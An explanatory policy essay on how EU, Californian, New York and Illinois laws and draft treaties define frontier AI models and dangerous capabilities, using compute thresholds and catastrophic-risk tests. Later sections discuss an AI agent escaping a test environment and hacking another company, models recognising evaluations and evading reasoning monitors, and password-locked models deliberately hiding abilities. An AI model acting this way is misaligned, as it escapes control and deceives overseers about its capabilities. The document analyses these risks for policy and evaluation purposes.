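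General-purpose models "with systemic risk" are a narrower category with heavier duties. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those at least equal to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. It presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. A company can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

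California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

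Developers above the revenue threshold count as large and have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The threshold covers all of a company's revenue but not the money it has raised from investors, so a start-up that had raised billions and sold little would stay below it.

"Catastrophic risk" has numbers of its own. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

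- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share value. The statute does not explain what makes oversight "meaningful", a word that diplomats in Geneva also found hard to define.

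New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as using the same core template.

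The state definitions combine a purpose test (designed for generality), a feature test (10^26 operations) and an effects test (50 people or $1 billion). The feature test matters most, because the statutes define catastrophic risk as something that only a frontier model can cause. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped somebody make a nerve agent, the reporting rules would not cover the incident, however many people died. California's whistleblower protection is an exception. It covers foundation models of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer is protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

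### Counting the operations

For language models there is a simple estimate of training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. To predict a token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for nearly every parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those.

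A model with 200 billion (2 × 10^11) parameters might be trained on 50 trillion (5 × 10^13) tokens. The product of these two numbers is 10^25, and six times that is 6 × 10^25, which puts the model above the EU threshold and below the American one.

The developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on further training, for example by rewarding the model for correct solutions to programming problems, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The model exceeds the American threshold only if this further training counts.

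| Law | After the first run: 6 × 10^25 | After later training by the same company: 1.1 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Still presumed to |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Not covered | Unclear |

All three state laws add the computing for later material changes to the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to that of the first training run. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU also requires providers to add up the computing used for pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

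The vetoed California bill was less clear. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The example model was not covered after its first training run, so the second rule could not apply to it. The bill did not specify whether the later training counted towards the thresholds in the first rule.

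The result also changes if a different company does the later training. Suppose the first developer publishes its model and a second company uses the 5 × 10^25 operations. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a natural reading, neither company qualifies, so the frontier model would have no frontier developer responsible for it. The Illinois wording is slightly different and leaves the point open.

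In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In this case the modification uses five-sixths, so the second company would have duties, though the Commission limits them to documenting the changes and the new training data.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

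California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The table compares the two bills, using the full text of SB 1047 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and the account of the penalties in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

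| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Covered model": over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | "Frontier model": over 10^26 operations |
| Company | Every developer of a covered model | Light duties for all frontier developers, fuller ones above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm | "Critical harm": mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, $500 million of damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people or $1 billion |
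| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn off models it controls | No such duty |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

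The names changed along with the duties, from "safe and secure" to "transparency", which describes a law that requires companies to explain what they do. The framing changed too, with the governor's office heading its announcement of SB 53 "advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry".

Newsom's stated objection to the first bill was largely about its definition. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill made no distinction based on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

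SB 53 does little to meet the first two complaints. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, and its revenue line concentrates the main duties on even fewer companies. Those duties do not depend on where anyone uses a model. The legislature in effect conceded Newsom's point about smaller models in its findings, which state that such models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, which suggests that the definition was not the real obstacle to the earlier bill.

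The duties changed far more between SB 1047 and SB 53. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and withhold any model it could not make safe enough. The attorney general could have held the developer liable for harm from models it controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Under SB 53, a company decides how to manage the risk, but it can be penalised for hiding its methods, misdescribing them, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework.

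Newsom's third complaint also loses most of its force under the new law, since a duty to publish a report is hardly a stringent standard for a basic function. The two things he disliked were connected, because a crude threshold is easier to accept when crossing it places little burden on a company, but looks arbitrary when it can stop a product launch. Britain made a similar trade in Dublin when it accepted the strict cluster munition criteria once it had protection for joint operations.

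Changes to the definition did help with other opponents. The committee lists the amendments that legislators made to meet objections in the summer of 2025. They raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, stopped covering foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the scope. They also lightened the bill's duties, including by removing audits planned for 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because the amendments came together, nobody can say which of them mattered to whom. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, although some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported it.

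The way the bill was developed also helped it become law. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to report on frontier AI, and Wiener's office revised his bill to "more closely align" with their recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. A governor would find it awkward to veto a bill based on a report he had requested. In *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) cited the report and the lack of federal standards as reasons for signing, and did not mention the compute threshold.

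New York's original bill, like SB 1047, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. Legislators then replaced much of the text, including the scope.

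Illinois then expanded the duties again without writing a new definition. It restored the audits that California had dropped and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from California's 15 days to 72 hours. Large developers already knew from the California law whether the definition covered them, so Illinois legislators only had to argue about the additions. This is some evidence that an agreed definition makes later controls easier to pass, even if the first law passed because its duties were lighter.

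### What the line misses

The simplest gap is specialised models. A system trained only on protein sequences, and perhaps sold only for drug discovery, is not "designed for generality of output", so the state laws don't cover it even if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Newsom had worried about small specialised models, but the enacted wording excludes large ones too.

A second gap involves small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Suppose a developer uses a large model to generate 10^13 tokens of worked answers, then trains a model of 2 × 10^10 parameters on them. By the same formula, training the small model takes only 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below either threshold, although it has learned from a much more capable system.

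Under the EU's method, the developer must add the computation used to generate the answers. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model only predicts and doesn't update its parameters. If the large model uses 2 × 10^12 parameters, generating the answers takes 4 × 10^25 operations, and the small model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The state statutes do not mention synthetic data, and even if they counted it, the total would stay below 10^26. The EU's method is also hard to apply when a company buys the answers from a competitor's public service, because the company usually doesn't know how large the competitor's model is and can only guess at the total.

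None of the thresholds counts computation at the time of use. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it produces a long chain of reasoning first, or if many copies work on the problem together. For the 200-billion-parameter model in the example, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. A million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as many, but the model's legal status stays the same. A developer that stays just under a threshold and lets customers use a lot of computation on each task could offer abilities that legislators expected only above it.

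The fourth problem is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training. The Assembly committee wrote in 2025 that the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may decrease. If it does, a model just under the computation threshold in a few years could match the frontier models that legislators had in mind in 2025, but the state laws would not treat it as a frontier model. The committee also noted a warning from Newsom's group of experts that computation alone might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk.

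More models are crossing the threshold as companies spend more. Only a handful exceeded 10^26 operations when Illinois passed its law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will not be at the frontier in the ordinary sense of being among the most advanced models at the time, so a fixed number cannot define the frontier for long. The EU's phrase about matching "the most advanced" models keeps up with the technology, but applying it requires measuring capabilities.

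### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these gaps and defend the thresholds as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. SB 53 directs California's technology department, when it advises on the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

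Computation does well on the first two. A developer can estimate it before buying any chips by multiplying parameters by tokens. A capability test can't be run until a model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. An evaluator who fails to get weapons advice from a model may have used poor prompts. The computation threshold is harder to verify than the cluster munition criteria, because inspecting a finished model doesn't reveal how many operations were used to train it. Outsiders can estimate the figure from the size of a data centre and the length of a training run, but the exact number is in the company's records.

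A first filter can wrongly include harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Under the state laws, including a harmless model places little burden on its developer. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to report critical safety incidents and publish its website, a contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Most companies already publish this information.

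Missing a dangerous model is worse, and the EU law guards against this better. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the 10^25 threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models. The criteria include the size of the data set, the results of capability tests and the number of business users. The American state laws have no similar provision. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its recommendations may include tests based on capabilities, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them. Until it does, models below the threshold are excluded whatever their capabilities. For models above it, large developers must also set their own capability thresholds and explain them.

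So the defence works for the EU but only partly for the states. The experts Newsom convened recommended something closer to the European model. They warned against relying on a single threshold and wanted policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number.

### Would an escaped test agent fall under the EU's research exemption?

The EU's definition also has a gap for systems still in development, because the Act exempts research and development. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, got out of a test environment and hacked another company's computers before its developer had released it, the Act might not cover the incident.

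The text of the definition favours the developer. A model used only for research, development or prototyping before release is not a general-purpose AI model, so the duties on general-purpose models don't apply. This argument holds regardless of the model's size or what it did.

The Commission would have two possible answers. One is that the exemption ends when a model reaches the market, and a company can "place a model on the market" without selling it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a provider builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to a model with systemic risk. If a company's engineers were already using the model for their daily work, the Commission could argue that the model was in service before the agent escaped.

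That argument is somewhat circular, because a model can pose "systemic risk" in the legal sense only if it is a general-purpose model, and an unreleased research model isn't one. The exception also comes from a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, which guides interpretation but is not binding as an article is.

The other answer depends on where the testing took place. Article 2(8) of the Act as adopted excludes research, testing and development before release from the whole law, except for "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into somebody else's computer is operating in real conditions, but its developer could reply that it had planned a test in a closed environment and that an accident is not a test. On that reading, a developer would have duties if it deliberately tested its agent on outside systems but none if it lost control of the agent. That would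 be odd for a law concerned with safety, but the drafters seem to have assumed that a model does not affect outsiders until somebody releases it.

The exemption covers only the period before release, so it would not apply to an agent running on a model that customers could already use.

The American laws do not have this problem, because they cover a developer from the moment it starts training a frontier model. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally, and in California they normally send the state a summary every three months. But the laws' definition of a "critical safety incident" might not include such an escape. Loss of control and theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception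 happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent hacked a company without hurting anyone or trying to deceive its developer, the developer would probably not have to mention it in any report.

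## How could a treaty define a dangerous AI capability?

American state laws on AI use computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, so they miss small models that are highly capable. A treaty could instead name the dangerous ability itself. Campaigners and researchers have tried this since October 2025, in texts that range from a single sentence to a draft with twenty numbered definitions. All of these texts face the same difficulty, because a ban on development needs a line that people can see in advance, but developers find out what a model can do only after training it.

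### A call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer; Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

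*Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence in a note below the sentence, not in the sentence itself. The note refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most" cognitive tasks. If an AI system beat every human at sixty out of a hundred test tasks, it would be a superintelligence under the press release but not under the note. Neither text lists the tasks, so testers could change the result by choosing different ones.

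Both descriptions are closest to an effects test, but they measure performance instead of harm. They would prohibit a system that outperformed everyone at every task even if it harmed no one, and allow a system that was good only at designing viruses.

The conditions for lifting the prohibition are just as open to interpretation. The institute's poll found that 64 percent of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe, but the institute did not say what level of support would count as "strong". It was also unclear whether the signers had asked for a ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the statement as one, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

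Vague wording can help build a coalition, as "unacceptable harm" did in the Oslo Process. But the governments in Oslo had promised to turn that phrase into a treaty within two years. The people who signed the superintelligence statement made no such promise, so they have not had to agree on what it means.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence by its potential effects, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but nobody can test whether an AI meets that definition.

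The draft gets around the problem by inferring a developer's purpose from something measurable. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission, the parties will presume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. They add that numerical caps avoid arguments about words, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

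The treaty's main cap on training would be 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American states' threshold and a tenth of the EU's. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, would exceed it, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. The cap on further training of models that existed before the treaty would be much lower.

Inspectors cannot tell from a finished model how much computation was used to train it, so the draft controls the chips. It requires any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so we can calculate how long the largest legal unmonitored cluster would take to reach each limit.

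| Training computation | Rule in the draft | Time on sixteen H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | 7 days |
| Above 10^23 | Banned for further training of existing models | 73 days |
| Above 10^24 | Banned for all models | 2 years |

The chip limit protects the main cap well, because few people would wait two years for a model that would be out of date before they finished it. But even at half speed, someone with sixteen chips could break the lower cap, which applies to existing models, in about five months without coming under inspection.

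The caps would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had taken about 8 × 10^25 at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. It doesn't define how much progress is "material" and leaves that decision to a technical body, subject to vetoes by the United States and China. The body's head could change the training caps or the list of banned research immediately, for thirty days.

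Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it might cover spellcheckers. They kept it because a narrower definition would encourage researchers to look for new methods outside it. Norway argued similarly in Geneva for describing autonomous weapons broadly.

They cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology, but it left states free to develop and build the lasers.

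No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. Ferguson (2026), who argues for AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an agreement between the United States and China.

### What governments wrote in 2026

Official texts on AI between the United States and China are much shorter. In May 2026, after Trump's visit to China, a Chinese spokesman said the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while China's State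 Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). However, the State Council's text kept the old term.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives the new name the meaning US law already gives AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had sixty days to draft a new definition for Congress. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions stay the same until Congress acts.

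The order took a word that campaigners had used for a future danger and applied it to every AI system in use. Under the official American definition, the October 2025 statement calls for a ban on all AI. The order also makes the agreement with China depend on a definition that may change, because "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" mean the same thing only while SI means AI. If Congress reserved the new term for the most advanced systems, the United States could report fewer incidents than China expected, and each government could cite its own text.

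"Incident" has no agreed meaning either. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not explain what would count as one. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. By November the two sides were planning a channel for "serious incidents" involving each country's models, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes). Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

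The US government has a reason to keep the texts loosely worded. Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation had already made the same objection in November 2025, when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that 166 states supported. Governments can hold a dialogue without defining its subject, because nobody has to decide whether a particular system breaks a rule.

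### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon

Governments that wanted a binding rule could borrow from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The problem there was comparable because many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. The convention's solution, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, works in four steps.

1. A chemical is toxic if its chemical action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. This includes nerve agents, but also chlorine and many medicines.
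2. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.
3. The types and quantities must fit that purpose. A waterworks can explain why it keeps tonnes of chlorine. A university laboratory could not explain a tonne of sarin.
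4. Three lists, called schedules, name the chemicals that states must declare and that inspectors check routinely. The lists guide inspection and do not limit the ban.

Two cases show why the last step matters. Chlorine is not on any of the lists, but the treaty's investigators concluded that Syria's air force violated the ban by dropping it on the town of Saraqib in 2018. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury that year was not listed either. States added its chemical family to the lists in 2019, but using it as a poison was already illegal.

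The criterion also avoids the "sole object" weakness of the 1899 gas declaration, because it covers an owner who intends to poison people even if they also have an innocent purpose.

Some of this would carry over to AI. A treaty could cover every system with a dangerous ability, however its developers built it, and require them to show that they had it for a permitted purpose. Inspectors could then compare the stated purpose with what they can measure. A company that claimed to be building a model for reading X-rays would have trouble explaining why it had used 10^26 operations to train it on computer code. Compute thresholds would work like the schedules, helping inspectors decide where to look first without making everything below them legal. MIRI's draft, by contrast, uses its main cap as the ban.

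The idea of quantity is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory needs only a few grammes of sarin for research, so a tonne is suspicious. An AI model is a file, and a company with one copy can make thousands, so a treaty would have to count the chips that run the model instead of the copies.

Toxicity is also easier to establish than an AI's abilities. Chemists analysing a sample of sarin will get the same result whoever owns it, but a model may do much better on a test when given different instructions, extra tools or a little more training.

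The chemical treaty's list of permitted purposes is the hardest part to apply to AI. The treaty permits research, but Scher and colleagues think AI research is the activity that needs controlling. They also fear that an AI could cause a catastrophe nobody intended, which an exemption for good intentions would not prevent.

Timing may also have helped the convention succeed. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. The two leading AI powers have made no such decision about their most advanced models.

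### One capability, three clauses

AI that carries out AI research on its own is a good test for drafters, because it is among the abilities that worry researchers most. If AI systems could improve their successors without waiting for people, progress might speed up sharply. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that this could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. A treaty could ban it with any of these clauses:

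- **Purpose:** "No party shall develop an AI system intended, as its sole function or as one of its functions, to carry out AI research without human direction."
- **Feature:** "No party shall allow an AI system to start training runs totalling more than 10^22 operations in a month, unless a person has approved each run."
- **Tested effect:** "No party shall allow the use of an AI system that, in a standard test and without human help, improves a reference model as much as the median expert does with the same time and computation."

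Here are three hypothetical systems. The first, a tuning program, tries different settings for a model by starting 500 small training runs a month, each of 10^20 operations. It does not devise new methods. The second, an office assistant, is a general model sold for writing letters and making spreadsheets, but it is also very good at designing AI experiments. The company's engineers use it for that and approve every run. The third is a research agent that a laboratory built to invent training methods. It chooses its experiments so well that it needs only 80 runs of 10^20 operations a month.

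| System | Purpose clause | Feature clause | Tested-effect clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning program | Arguably banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Office assistant | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Research agent | Banned, if inspectors can prove its purpose | Allowed | Banned, if it performs at its best |

The feature clause gets the two most important cases wrong. It bans the harmless tuning program, which uses 5 × 10^22 operations a month, and allows the dangerous research agent, which uses 8 × 10^21. Lowering the limit to catch the agent would also catch many more harmless programs. Efficiency is part of what makes a research agent dangerous, so a limit on computation is least likely to catch the best ones.

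The phrase "one of its functions" in the purpose clause comes from the laser protocol, and it prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by giving a research system a second use. The clause still does not cover the office assistant, because its developer did not set out to build a researcher. General models acquire many abilities that their developers did not specifically plan, so the developers' intentions are a poor guide to what a model can do.

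The tested-effect clause comes closest to the actual worry, but its result depends on details the testers choose, such as the time limit. In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR published *RE-Bench*, which compared AI agents with human experts on open-ended machine learning tasks. The best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The clause would therefore have banned those agents if the test lasted two hours but not if it lasted 32.

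A combination modeled on the chemical treaty would handle these three systems better. Any AI that passed the test would be illegal unless its owner held it for a permitted purpose and kept its computation and human supervision consistent with that purpose. The company could keep its office assistant because engineers approve every run. The laboratory would have to give up the research agent or put people in charge of it. Inspectors would visit because the tuning program uses so much computation, but they could soon see that it was harmless. This approach would require many inspectors in private laboratories, and it would still rely on the test.

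### Observed or expected

A treaty's drafters must also decide when a system counts as having a dangerous capability. Some AI companies have faced this question in their safety policies, which list capabilities that require extra precautions. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it.

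The difference mattered in November 2026. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the policy had used only the word "observed", the company would by its own account have been below the threshold.

An outside assessment makes the line between the two words look less clear. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used the company's internal data to estimate how quickly its models were improving at well-specified tasks. The rate was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated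 the acceleration. A reader of METR's assessment alone could reasonably conclude that the acceleration had already happened.

Both accounts can be true. METR measured tasks with clear criteria for success, and much research has less clear criteria. The company may also have wanted stronger evidence before saying it had observed what its policy describes. But a treaty would need to specify which measurement counts, because two honest parties could look at the same laboratory and disagree.

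For a ban on development, "expected" is a more useful word than "observed." A test based on observed capabilities takes effect only once the dangerous system exists, and Scher and colleagues argue that by then a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. But outsiders can't inspect an expectation, so a company could avoid the rule by predicting slower progress. Anthropic chose its own threshold and announced that it had crossed it, which a government hiding a military project would not do.

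Access to evidence is a problem whichever of the two words a treaty uses. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. American inspectors would want the same kind of information from a Chinese laboratory, which would have a stronger reason to refuse than Anthropic did. Vaynman and Volpe predicted this problem for technologies whose inspection reveals too many other secrets.

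### When the model knows it is a test

A further weakness of any rule that relies on tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. OpenAI reported signs of this in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs than before of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That matters because testers would look in a model's written reasoning, among other places, for a decision to do badly on purpose.

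In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The cars met the legal limit in the laboratory but emitted many times that amount on the road. An AI developer could similarly train a model to recognise a research test and fail it. A model could also learn to do this without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's finding does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra hid any abilities, since students who know they are taking an exam usually try harder. But the possibility that a model could hide abilities is a problem for a treaty, because a low score would no longer reassure the other parties.

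One reply is to treat high and low scores differently. A model that designs an excellent experiment has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested, so a high score should be enough to establish the capability. A low score should count only if the testers have tried hard to get a better one. The tested-effect clause could require the developer to show that a low score reflects what the model can do.

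Testers can also train a model on a task before measuring its performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to hide abilities unless the user supplied a password. Training them on a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities without the password. This is encouraging, but those models were following a simple rule. A more capable model that was trying to resist might be harder to train, and good demonstrations are scarce for research that no human has managed to do.

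A third approach is to judge a model by its ordinary work, much as European regulators responded to the emissions scandal by testing cars on the road. METR's assessment of Anthropic did this, using internal data about the company's actual progress. A model that secretly held back in everyday research would not speed that research up, so it would be less of a worry until it stopped holding back. This is probably the most reliable evidence available, but it is also what companies least want to share.

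A compute limit is still worth keeping in a treaty as a trigger for closer inspection, because a chip performs the same number of operations whether or not the model detects a test. As the only rule, however, the limit would have misclassified two of the three invented systems.

### From "AI safety" to "AI security"

All these clauses depend on governments being willing to discuss dangerous capabilities, but official language has moved away from the subject. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and South Korea held another in Seoul in 2024. The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was the AI Action Summit, and the one after that, in New Delhi, was the AI Impact Summit. Shortly after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A few months later, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

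"Safety" covers accidents and unfair treatment as well as deliberate attacks, while "security" suggests an enemy, such as a terrorist or a foreign state. If an AI escaped its developer's control with no enemy involved, that would be a safety problem, but officials might argue about whether it was also a security problem. The American proposal for alerts about "national security threats" could raise the same question.

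*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) gives evidence that policy changed along with the names. Britain's institute said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The American centre gained the task of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct about AI risks in 2023, but their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

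Later American policy fits the pattern. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In June Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson puts the renamed centre's budget at $10 million, less than some companies pay a single senior researcher.

The timing suggests that the new names mostly followed the change in policy. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, about eighteen months after proposing such rules. This reversal came more than a year before the British institute changed its name. Kraus links it to France's wish to protect the French AI company Mistral, and also to industry lobbying, competition with China and the visible success of the technology. The Trump administration then pushed other governments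 further in the same direction.

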